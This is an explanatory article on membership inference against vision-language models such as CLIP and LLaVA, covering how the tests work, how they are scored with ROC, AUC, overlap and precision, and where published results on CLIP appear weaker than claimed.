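# Membership inference against pretrained vision-language models

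## What does it mean to test whether an image-text pair was in the training data?

Membership inference is the task of using a trained model to work out whether a particular item was in its training data. For vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, the item is usually an image paired with its accompanying text. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, converts images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and gives matching images and texts similar vectors. A generative vision-language model, such as LLaVA, generates text from an image and a prompt.

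Suppose a hospital wants to know whether one of its chest scans and the radiologist's report on it were used as a pair to train a medical model that anyone can download. Two such models, BiomedCLIP (contrastive) and LLaVA-Med (generative), were trained on PMC-OA, a collection of figures and captions from open-access medical papers. The scan could have entered the training data through a published case report or a web crawl, or someone could have handed it over. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) raises the risk of web crawls collecting patients' diagnostic images. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a class action accusing the University of Chicago Medical Center of giving Google thousands of patients' records for AI development without anonymising them.

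Statisticians had long asked whether one person's data was in a pooled medical dataset. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the question to machine learning and explained why revealing membership alone can do harm. If a model concerns a disease, learning that a patient's record helped train it can reveal that the patient has the disease. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, then formalized the question and proposed a test that takes little computation. It uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits an item, which training reduces. Most papers call such a procedure a "membership inference attack". "Membership test" is more neutral, since an auditor and a snoop can run the same procedure.

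### The membership game

Given a model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers adjusted during training) and an image-text pair $(x, t)$, the test classifies the pair as a member or non-member of the training data. Nearly every test computes a score meant to be higher for members and classifies the pair as a member if the score is above some threshold.

Researchers define success with a game. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets out the following version.

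1. A challenger draws a training set at random from some source of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an item from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh item from the same source, one that is not in the training set.
3. The tester receives the item but not the result of the toss.
4. The tester may query the model and draw more data from the source, and then guesses heads or tails.

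Blind guessing wins half the time. What makes the game useful is that both branches of the toss draw from the same source. Yeom and colleagues proved that in their version the item on its own gives nothing away: before the tester touches the model, the chance that the item is a member is exactly one half, whatever the item looks like. Any success beyond that comes from the model. (Their version differs in one detail. The fresh item may happen to be in the training set too. If the rules exclude that, as in the steps above, a tester can gain a sliver of advantage by noting that very common items are more likely to have been drawn already.)

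The game measures the model only if members and non-members come from the same source. If the challenger took members from a hospital's 2015 archive and non-members from this year's scans, a tester could win by recognising the newer scanner. Gomez (2026) argues in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* that most published tests of CLIP have had this flaw.

The hospital's situation also differs from the game, because nobody tossed a coin to decide whether to include its scan, and the chance that the scan was in the data, before any test, may be far from one half. But the tester still has to make the same comparison, which Carlini and colleagues describe as distinguishing a world in which the developers trained with the item from one in which they trained without it. Only one of those two models exists. For a small classifier, a tester can imitate the missing one by training substitutes,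 known as shadow models, with and without the item. Almost no one could do this for CLIP, because a single training run takes 18 days on hundreds of advanced graphics processors, according to Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*.

### How a contrastive model learns from a pair

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each is a neural network that outputs a vector, and CLIP scales every vector to length one. The inner product of an image's vector and a text's vector is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

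Training takes a batch of $n$ pairs at a time and calculates the similarity of every image with every text. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The $n$ entries with $i = j$ belong to true pairs; the other $n^2 - n$ are mismatches. The loss, called symmetric InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

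The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. Minimizing $L$ therefore raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption in the batch. At a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP's training started, the right caption gets a probability of about 0.67. At 0.01, the lowest value the training allowed, it gets more than 0.99.

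This loss depends on the other pairs in the batch as well as the pair being tested. The hospital does not know which pairs shared the batch during training, so it can calculate the loss only by choosing the other pairs itself. Cosine similarity requires no other pairs, which is one reason the earliest tests on CLIP used it.

### How a generative model learns from a pair, and in what order

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA from three parts. A vision encoder from CLIP converts the image into a grid of vectors. A projector, which is a single matrix in the first LLaVA, converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model uses these visual tokens and the prompt to produce an answer, one token at a time.

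For an image $x$, a prompt $q$ and an answer $a$ of $L$ tokens, the model's probability for the answer and the next-token loss are

$$p_\theta(a \mid x, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid x, q, a_{<i}), \qquad \ell = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid x, q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before the $i$-th. Say the report places a nodule "in the left lower lobe". If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.99 it adds 0.01. A low loss is not proof of anything by itself, of course. A good model may get "left" from the scan.

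Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, although the predictions also depend on the image and the prompt. *GroundAnything* (2026) describes a more recent model that follows the same rule for its image-text data. So if the developers put the radiologist's report in the prompt, as background to a question, the model was never trained to predict it.

Training happens in stages, with different data and different parts of the model in play. In LLaVA's case:

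- CLIP's encoders had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs.
- To align the projector, Liu and colleagues used 595,000 pairs with their original captions. They froze the vision encoder and the language model, meaning that training left those weights alone.
- For instruction tuning they used 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images, and updated the projector and the language model. The vision encoder stayed frozen.

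According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers still usually freeze the encoder and the language model during alignment, but they now update all the weights during instruction tuning, and many finish with a round of reinforcement learning. Instead of training in these stages, some mix images into the language model's early training.

Membership therefore depends on the training stage. If the scan was among CLIP's 400 million pairs but in neither of LLaVA's own datasets, LLaVA's developers could truthfully say that they never trained on it, even though their model's encoder learned from it. Outsiders cannot rule this out because OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data, so an image that a study labels a "non-member" of LLaVA may have been in its encoder's training data. To avoid this problem, Miyamoto and colleagues built a LLaVA-type model on a different encoder whose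 2.3 billion training pairs are public, and they keep separate lists of members and non-members for the encoder, the projector and the instruction tuning.

### What a training step leaves behind

In both families, training consists of a great many small corrections to the weights. The gradient of the loss on an item is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Taken together, the numbers point in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. A training step goes the opposite way:

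$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \sum_{(x,t)\in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_{\text{old}}; x, t)$$

Here $B$ is the batch, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small constant. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$ has a loss of 4 and a gradient of 4 at $w = 5$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the step moves $w$ to 4.6 and the loss drops to 2.56. In general, a small step on one item lowers that item's loss by roughly $\eta$ times the square of the gradient norm (the gradient's length).

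Each training step on the hospital's pair changed the weights in the direction that most quickly improved the fit to that pair. A membership test looks for the trace of these changes, which is faint for two reasons. First, a step on one scan with a nodule also improves the fit to other patients' scans with nodules, so only the extra improvement on the pair itself is evidence that the pair was in the training data. Second, later steps on other data keep changing the weights. CLIP's training made 32 passes over its data in batches of 32,768, or about 390,000 steps, and any one pair was used in 32 of them.

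A model has overfitted when it fits its training data better than fresh data from the same source. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is enough to make membership tests work, but that it isn't necessary.

The trace may show up in the gradient as well as in the loss. Gomez reasons that training drives the gradient at each member pair towards zero, because the pair's loss stops changing once its similarity is good enough, while an unseen pair still has a nonzero gradient. (His gradient is taken with respect to the image and text vectors, not the weights.) This is an intuition and not a theorem, because training strictly drives only the sum of the gradients towards zero, and the individual gradients need not vanish. For example, with one weight and two training items whose losses are $(w-2)^2$ and $(w-4)^2$, training settles at $w = 3$, where the gradients are 2 and −2. A model with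 billions of weights has far more room to fit its items separately, which makes the intuition plausible there, but experiments still have to confirm it.

LLaVA's alignment stage updates only the projector and keeps the other weights frozen. If the scan was first used in training at this stage, any trace it left then is in the projector.

### Image, text, pair or near-copy?

"Did they train on our scan and its report?" runs together four questions, and the answers can differ.

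Much of the work on generative models tests only whether the developers trained on the image; *DistractMIA* (2026), for example, defines membership by the image alone. This is because developers replace web captions, which are short and noisy, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*. The makers of LLaVA-OneVision had other companies' models generate 99.8% of its "high-quality knowledge" data, and those of Molmo used transcripts of people describing the images aloud. For LLaVA's instruction data, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and lists of object positions. The hospital's scan could therefore be a member even if the model was never trained on the accompanying report.

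The model may have trained on a report's text without the scan, since the report could have been in the language model's text-only data. *GroundAnything* mixes plain text with image-text data even in a stage meant for joint training. Stock phrases also make it harder to tell whether a particular report was in the training data, because a sentence like "no acute abnormality" occurs in many reports.

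One version of the question is whether the model was trained on the image and text as a pair, since both could be in the data without ever appearing together. The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues tests for the pair as a unit, because a medical image and its diagnostic report belong together, and uses shuffled captions to check that the test responds to the pairing. This is probably the most informative version of the question for the hospital. A scan may circulate as a figure in a journal, but if the full report was never published, finding the two paired in the training data suggests that they came from the hospital's own records or from someone who had them.

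*Did they train on a near-copy?* Miyamoto and colleagues decide membership by MD5 hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one pixel changes the fingerprint, so a scan saved again in another format would not count as a member. But developers routinely alter images. CLIP's training cropped them at random, and the pipeline that Gomez used shrinks large images and blurs faces, so almost certainly no model processed the exact file in the hospital's archive. The patient's privacy hardly depends on an exact match, and the tests don't seem to either. When the 2026 paper's team fine-tuned a model on compressed, blurred or noisy copies and tested it with the originals, their test worked nearly as well as before. This helps the hospital, but a test that tolerates altered copies might also react to a different scan of the same patient taken a minute later.

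Near-copies can also make researchers' own labels less reliable. Ko and colleagues removed overlaps between their datasets by comparing web addresses and texts, which would miss an image reposted elsewhere with a new caption. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found many of the same photographs in three of LLaVA-OneVision's training datasets, so one image can appear in the training data several times, with a different text each time.

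### Who can see what

How much a tester can do depends on access, for which there are three usual levels.

With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's outputs. For a generative model, the strictest form is access to the generated text alone, which is what *DistractMIA* assumes and what an ordinary chatbot customer has. Black-box access to a contrastive model is much more informative. Ko and colleagues assume a service that returns the image and text vectors, from which anyone can calculate the cosine similarity.

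With grey-box access, a tester also sees the probabilities behind the model's outputs. Only some commercial services report these for each token, and without them a tester cannot calculate the next-token loss directly. The 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues calls access to token probabilities black-box, while Miyamoto and colleagues call it grey-box.

White-box access means having the model's weights and so being able to compute gradients. For a closed commercial model, only the developer, its internal auditors, and those who can compel disclosure, such as a regulator or a court, can get this access. Anyone can get it for a model with published weights, so the hospital in the example could run any test on BiomedCLIP or LLaVA-Med.

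Even with the published weights, which are normally the final ones, the hospital could calculate the gradient on its pair only as of the end of training, not the gradient that the pair produced when the developers used it. The hospital would also lack the training text if the developers rewrote it. Many tests also need reference data, meaning items of known membership, to set their threshold. Known non-members are easy to find because, as Ko and colleagues note, anything first posted after the model's release qualifies. Known members are harder to find unless the developers have said what they trained on.

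## How is a membership test scored?

Researchers evaluate a membership test by running it on items whose membership they already know, then plotting one histogram of the members' scores and another of the non-members'. If the test works, the members' histogram lies further to the right, but the two nearly always overlap. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, explain why the histograms overlap when the score is based on a language model's loss. A member can have a high loss because it is complicated (a text that switches between languages, say), and a non-member can have a very low loss because it is repetitive. When they divided each text's loss by a measure of how varied its words were, the histograms overlapped less and their test identified more members.

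### From two histograms to a curve

The most common measures come from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Radiologists later adopted them to measure how well a reading separates ill patients from healthy ones. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal).

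| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scans | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal scans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

For a membership test, put "non-member" for "normal", "member" for "abnormal" and "score" for "rating". The arithmetic is the same.

Suppose the reader flags every scan rated 4 or 5. That catches 44 of the 51 abnormal scans, a true positive rate (TPR) of 86%. It also wrongly flags 13 of the 58 normal ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 22%. Flagging only the 5s lowers the TPR to 65% and the FPR to 3%. For a score $S$ and a threshold $c$,

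$$\text{TPR}(c) = P(S > c \mid \text{member}), \qquad \text{FPR}(c) = P(S > c \mid \text{non-member})$$

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies across its full range. A useless test flags the same share of members and non-members at every threshold, so its curve is the diagonal.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with a tie counting as half. In the example, the normal and abnormal scans can be paired in 58 × 51 = 2,958 ways. The reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,642 of these pairs, counting ties as halves, so the AUC is 0.893. Hanley and McNeil stress that this interpretation holds for histograms of any shape. Only the order of the scores matters, so taking the logarithm of every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

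TPR at a fixed FPR is one point on the curve. The tester sets the threshold so that a stated share of non-members, such as 1%, scores above it, then reports the share of members that scores above it. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when half the items are members, or $(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR})/2$. For the CT scans, balanced accuracy is highest, at 82%, when the reader flags the 4s and 5s.

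### The area the histograms share

The overlap coefficient measures how much of the two histograms coincides. Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo (2026), in *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient*, trace it to Weitzman (1970). If $f_M$ and $f_N$ are the densities (smoothed histograms, each with a total area of one) of the members' and non-members' scores, the overlap is

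$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\{f_M(s), f_N(s)\}\, ds$$

The overlap is 1 when the two score distributions are identical and 0 when no score occurs in both. For the CT scans, adding the smaller of the two shares at each rating gives 6% + 4% + 4% + 19% + 3% = 36%, or 0.36.

Total variation distance measures the area that the histograms do not share:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |f_M(s) - f_N(s)|\, ds = 1 - \text{overlap}$$

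*An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (2022) includes this identity. It holds because the difference between two numbers is their sum minus twice the smaller one. For the scans, the distance is 0.64.

Total variation distance also limits how well a tester can do using only the score. On a balanced set, the best rule is to guess "member" wherever the members' density is higher than the non-members'. TPR minus FPR then equals the total variation distance, and balanced accuracy is 1 − overlap/2. For the scans this is 82%, which matches the figure above.

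A single threshold doesn't always reach this limit. In medical statistics, the largest gap between TPR and FPR at any one threshold is called the Youden index, and *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) equates it with one minus the overlap. Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues note that this holds only if the two densities cross once. If they cross twice, members might be common at both very low and very high scores, and one threshold cannot capture both groups.

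The word "overlap" has meanings in this field other than the overlap coefficient. *Are Neuro-Inspired Multi-Modal Vision-Language Models Resilient to Membership Inference Privacy Leakage?* (2025) measures "lexical overlap", the word pairs that a generated caption shares with a reference caption. Gradients may also overlap, meaning that they point in similar directions, and datasets overlap when they share some items. A low value of any one of these four quantities implies nothing about the others.

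### Converting AUC into overlap

Papers usually report the AUC and leave out the overlap. Readers can calculate the overlap from the AUC if both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, because both measures then depend only on $d$, the gap between the two means divided by $\sigma$.

Take a random member's score and subtract a random non-member's. The difference follows a normal curve with mean $d\sigma$ and variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$,

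$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The two curves cross halfway between their means, $d/2$ standard deviations from each. The shared area consists of the members' tail below the crossing and the non-members' tail above it. Each has area $\Phi(-d/2)$, so

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.941 corresponds to 1.563 on the standard normal curve, because 94.1% of the curve's area lies below that point. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $d = 2.21$. Each tail beyond $d/2 = 1.105$ has an area of about 0.134, so the overlap is about 0.27. The table adds two more cases and gives the best balanced accuracy, $\Phi(d/2)$, and the TPR at 1% FPR, $\Phi(d - 2.326)$. The second formula uses 2.326 because 1% of a normal curve's area lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean.

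| AUC | $d$ | Overlap | Best balanced accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.941 | 2.21 | 0.27 | 87% | 45% |
| 0.872 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 79% | 24% |
| 0.534 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 52% | 1.4% |

Gomez measured the highest of these AUCs, 0.872, for cosine similarity on a CLIP model trained on only four million pairs. He measured the lowest, 0.534, for a test that combines the loss with the gradient norm, on a model trained on 400 million pairs. The two histograms still share 42% of their area at an AUC of 0.872, and they are almost identical at 0.534.

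These conversions assume that scores follow normal curves of equal spread, which Gomez found to fit CLIP's similarities well. The CT ratings are far from normal, with most scans rated at one end of the scale or the other, but the formulas still convert their AUC of 0.893 to an overlap of 0.38, close to the 0.36 counted directly.

Unequal spreads do more damage. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give the AUC for normal curves with any means and spreads:

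$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_M - \mu_N}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_N^2}}\right)$$

If the means are equal, the AUC is 0.5 however widely the scores are spread. But if the members' scores are spread twice as widely as the non-members', the overlap is 0.68 instead of 1, and the test finds 12% of the members at an FPR of 1%. If the two spreads are swapped, the AUC and the overlap stay the same, but the test finds almost no members at that FPR because the highest scores now belong to non-members.

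### What an average can hide

Carlini and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary tests. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and gives random answers for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, even though the first identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and the second has little practical use. AUC doesn't distinguish them any better, since it is about 0.5005 for the first test (the paper prints 51%, which looks like an error). Part of the problem is that AUC averages over every FPR, including those above 50%, where a test wrongly flags more than half of all non-members and is of no practical use.

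They found the reverse problem in a real test, which was good at ruling images out but very poor at identifying members. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and ran the loss test of Yeom and colleagues on it. Balanced accuracy was 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1% the test identified no members, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

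Carlini and colleagues therefore asked researchers to report the TPR at a very low FPR, 0.1% or less, and to publish the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the low-FPR region. They argue that a test breaches privacy if it reliably exposes even a few people.

Tests that use gradients also need to be scored at low false positive rates (FPRs), not just by AUC. In *ImpMIA* (2025), a test based on the gradient norm reached an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, level with the paper's own method, but failed at low FPRs.

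TPR at a low FPR is still an average over members. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues (2024) in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the TPR for one item was 99.9%. Measuring the rate for one item requires training many shadow models, which is infeasible for CLIP. According to *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026), models are much more likely to memorise outliers and rare subgroups than typical items. A low average therefore gives a hospital little reassurance about a scan of a very rare tumour.

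The FPR is also an average. Jälkö and colleagues show that with a single threshold for all items, the FPR differs from item to item. A plain chest scan with a standard report might score highly on any competent model, whether or not the scan was in its training data. If a study's average FPR is 1%, the rate could therefore be 10% for this scan and close to zero for an unusual one.

### How likely is a flagged pair to be a member?

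An FPR of 1% does not mean that 1% of flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that were members to begin with. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use this formula for precision, the probability that a flagged item is a member, with $\pi$ for the base rate:

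$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Gomez's combined test had a TPR of 1.75% at an FPR of 1% on the model trained on 400 million pairs. If half of 10,000 candidate pairs were members, the test would flag about 88 members and 50 non-members, so a flagged pair would have about a 64% chance of being a member. If only 100 were members, it would flag about two of them and 99 non-members, and the chance would fall to 1.7%.

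A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, here 1.75. This is a weak test, so the final odds depend mostly on the tester's starting odds. Someone who starts at even odds ends at 1.75 to 1, and someone who starts at 1 to 99 ends at 1.75 to 99.

Before running a test, the hospital should estimate how likely it is that the model trained on its scan. The odds are good if the scan appeared in an open-access case report and the developers trained on PMC-OA. If the scan never left the hospital's archive, the odds are poor, and a test would have to be far stronger for its flag to change that.

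Researchers disagree about which numbers to report. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision because neither depends on the base rate, which testers often don't know. Jebreel and colleagues object that a low FPR alone doesn't account for how rare members usually are. They require a precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10%, a rate they consider generous to the tester. By the formula, the TPR must then be at least 171 times the FPR. No test could pass at an FPR of 1%, since even one that found every member would have a precision of only 92%.

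The two positions are compatible because TPR and FPR are properties of the test, whereas the base rate depends on the case. A study can therefore supply only the TPR and FPR, and whoever applies the test to a particular scan has to supply and justify the base rate.

### How many items does a claim need?

All of these measures are estimates from a sample, often a small one. According to *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025), two test sets for generative vision-language models, VL-MIA/Flickr and VL-MIA/DALL-E, contain 600 and 592 images, half of them members.

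Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of the AUC, which is the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw. For $n_M$ members, $n_N$ non-members and a true AUC of $A$,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_M - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_N - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_M\, n_N}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random members both outscore one random non-member, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random member outscores two random non-members. For a useless test, both equal 1/3 because each of the three items is equally likely to score lowest or highest. With $n$ members and $n$ non-members, the formula then reduces to roughly $1/\sqrt{6n}$.

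With 300 members and 300 non-members, the standard error of the AUC is 0.024, so a useless test will have an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 about 95% of the time. An AUC of 0.534 on such a set is therefore no evidence that the test works. Gomez's benchmark has 27,000 of each, which reduces the standard error to 0.0025 and puts the same 0.534 more than 13 standard errors above chance. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 90 times as many items make it only about nine times smaller.

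The formula also raises a doubt about Gomez's conclusion that only his combined test gave a result distinguishable from chance. Another of his tests averages a pair's similarity over 50 runs, randomly switching off a fifth of the network's units each time. Its AUC was 0.526, more than ten standard errors above 0.5 if he scored it on all the items. His margin of ±0.35 percentage points for the combined test's TPR is also too wide for 27,000 members, which would give about ±0.16. It fits about 5,400 members, so perhaps he scored some results on part of the data. The doubt matters little in practice, because the averaging test found only 0.60% of members at an FPR of 1%, which is worse than random guessing.

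Measuring a low FPR takes far more non-members than measuring AUC. With 300 non-members, an FPR of 1% corresponds to three images, which determine where the threshold goes, and an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to less than one image. Even zero false positives among the 300 would not establish that a test's FPR is below 1%, since a test with a true FPR of 1% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Test sets of this size are therefore too small to check the standard that Carlini and colleagues set.

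*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8211 for LLaVA-1.5 on 300 members and 300 non-members from a Flickr-based set. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.017 and a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.85, so a sample of this size is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for an effect this large. But the interval accounts only for sampling error. The non-members in VL-MIA/Flickr are photographs uploaded after 1 January 2024, and if newer photographs score differently for reasons unrelated to training, a larger sample will only measure that difference more precisely.

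## How do tests based on similarity, loss and output text work?

The easiest scores to obtain for a membership test come from a model's normal outputs, which are vectors for a contrastive model and token probabilities or text for a generative one. Nearly all these tests assume that a model fits its training items slightly better than items it hasn't seen, or responds to them more consistently. The tests differ in how they measure this and in what the tester needs.

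For most of the published results below, the researchers who invented the test also assembled its members and non-members, often from different sources. Gomez later tested CLIP models on matched splits and found far weaker results for the large models.

### Thresholds on a pair's similarity

In the simplest test on a contrastive model, the hospital submits its scan and report, calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors the model returns, and flags the pair as a member if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The hospital needs access only to the vectors. Training on the contrastive loss raises the similarity of true pairs, so the test assumes that pairs from the training data will be more similar than other true pairs.

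Ko and colleagues measured how well this worked in 2023. Their main targets were three OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the public LAION dataset. They also tested three models trained on CC12M, a set of about 12 million web images with captions. Members came from each model's training set and non-members from other public collections. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.79 for the LAION models and 0.67 to 0.70 for the CC12M models. Their published counts of correct answers for one experiment are consistent with an evaluation set of roughly 40,000 pairs.

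The paper's abstract describes this as "over 75% membership identification accuracy", but the figures match the AUCs in its results. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the highest AUC, 0.788, would mean a balanced accuracy of about 71%. The same distributions would give a TPR of 12% at an FPR of 1%, but the test found only 4.9% of members at that FPR. Some non-members rank near the top because their captions describe exactly what is in the picture, which gives them very high similarity.

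To strengthen the test, Ko and colleagues also altered each image in several ways, such as cropping, rotating and flipping it. They had noticed that these changes lowered the similarity to the caption more for members than for non-members. With $s$ for similarity and $T_1, \dots, T_K$ for the alterations, the score becomes

$$\text{score}(x,t) = s(x,t) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(x,t) - s(T_k(x),t)\big]$$

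For example, suppose two pairs both have a similarity of 0.30. The first pair's similarity falls to 0.26 when the image is cropped and 0.27 when it is rotated, while the second pair's falls to 0.28 and 0.29. Adding both drops to the original similarity gives scores of 0.37 and 0.33, so the first pair ranks higher. This method raised AUC by less than one point for the largest LAION model and by eight points for one of the CC12M models. At an FPR of 1%, the test still found fewer than 10% of members.

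### Mining likely members

The third test by Ko and colleagues uses the fact that known non-members are easier to find than known members. It is weakly supervised, meaning it trains a classifier on labels, some of which are wrong.

1. The tester collects pairs first posted after the model's release, which must be non-members, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their similarities.
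2. The tester scrapes a large pool of older pairs of unknown membership and labels as "members" those with a similarity of at least $\mu + \lambda\sigma$. Ko and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 0.5$. If the non-members average 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the cut-off is 0.26.
3. The tester trains a classifier to separate the supposed members from the known non-members. Its input is the full image and text vectors, not just their similarity.
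4. The classifier then scores the pair in question.

The test still needs only black-box access, plus the scraped data. It assumes that members with high similarity share other features with members with ordinary similarity, so a classifier trained on the high-similarity members will also find the others. The whole procedure took about 26 minutes.

| Test | AUC, largest LAION model | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC, CC12M model (ResNet-50) | TPR at 1% FPR |
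|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.788 | 4.9% | 0.665 | 2.2% |
| With altered images | 0.795 | 8.4% | 0.745 | 9.5% |
| Weakly supervised | 0.941 | 76% | 0.795 | 37% |

Two details in the same paper give reason to doubt the finding of three quarters of the members at an FPR of 1%, which would be a very strong result for a model trained on 400 million pairs. First, Ko and colleagues ran a control in which they skipped the similarity cut-off and labelled randomly chosen pairs from the pool as members. About 38% of these labels were wrong, yet for two LAION models the resulting classifiers found 70% and 71% of members at an FPR of 1%, against 65% and 72% with the recommended cut-off. Overall accuracy did fall, from 81% to 74%, but the similarity score, which was meant to provide the evidence of membership, contributed very little at low FPRs. Second, members and non-members came from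 different datasets. The vectors also encode what an image shows and how its caption reads, so the classifier may have learned what LAION pairs look like.

Every test also did better on the models with more training data. Ko and colleagues suggest that the CC12M models overfitted more, but overfitting should make members easier to find, not harder.

They mixed sources for a practical reason. The published OpenCLIP models had trained on all of LAION, which left no LAION pairs to serve as non-members, and a model they trained on a subset of 240 million pairs was much worse. They also argue that a real tester would face the same mixture, because the developer would use one dataset and the tester would scrape another. This is true, but the test could still mistake a hospital's scan for a member if the scan resembles the members for reasons unrelated to training.

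### Comparing copies of one image

The hospital may want to test the scan without the report. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that needs only the image encoder's output. It assumes that an encoder produces more similar vectors for altered copies of an image if it trained on that image. Some contrastive methods train on images alone and directly pull the vectors of two altered copies together. CLIP does this only indirectly, by pulling the vectors of randomly cropped versions of an image towards the vector of the same caption.

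The test makes 10 altered copies of the image, obtains their vectors and calculates the cosine similarity of each of the 45 pairs. In the simplest version, the score is the average of these similarities. Two other versions pass all 45 to a classifier. To set the threshold or train the classifier, the tester first trains their own small encoder, so that they know which images it was trained on.

On small encoders trained for 1,600 passes over 10,000 images, the best version was right 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset and on how much the tester knew about the encoder. Liu, Jia and colleagues then tested OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret. Their "potential members" were 1,000 images from Google searches for common words such as "clock" and "bus". They made 1,000 non-members by joining pairs of other search results side by side. They repeated this with Flickr. Accuracy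 was between 66% and 75%.

This is poor evidence about CLIP because nobody knows how many of the potential members were in the training data, and the composite images would probably score low on any encoder. If one random crop shows mostly the bus on the left and another mostly the clock on the right, their vectors will differ whether or not the encoder was trained on the image.

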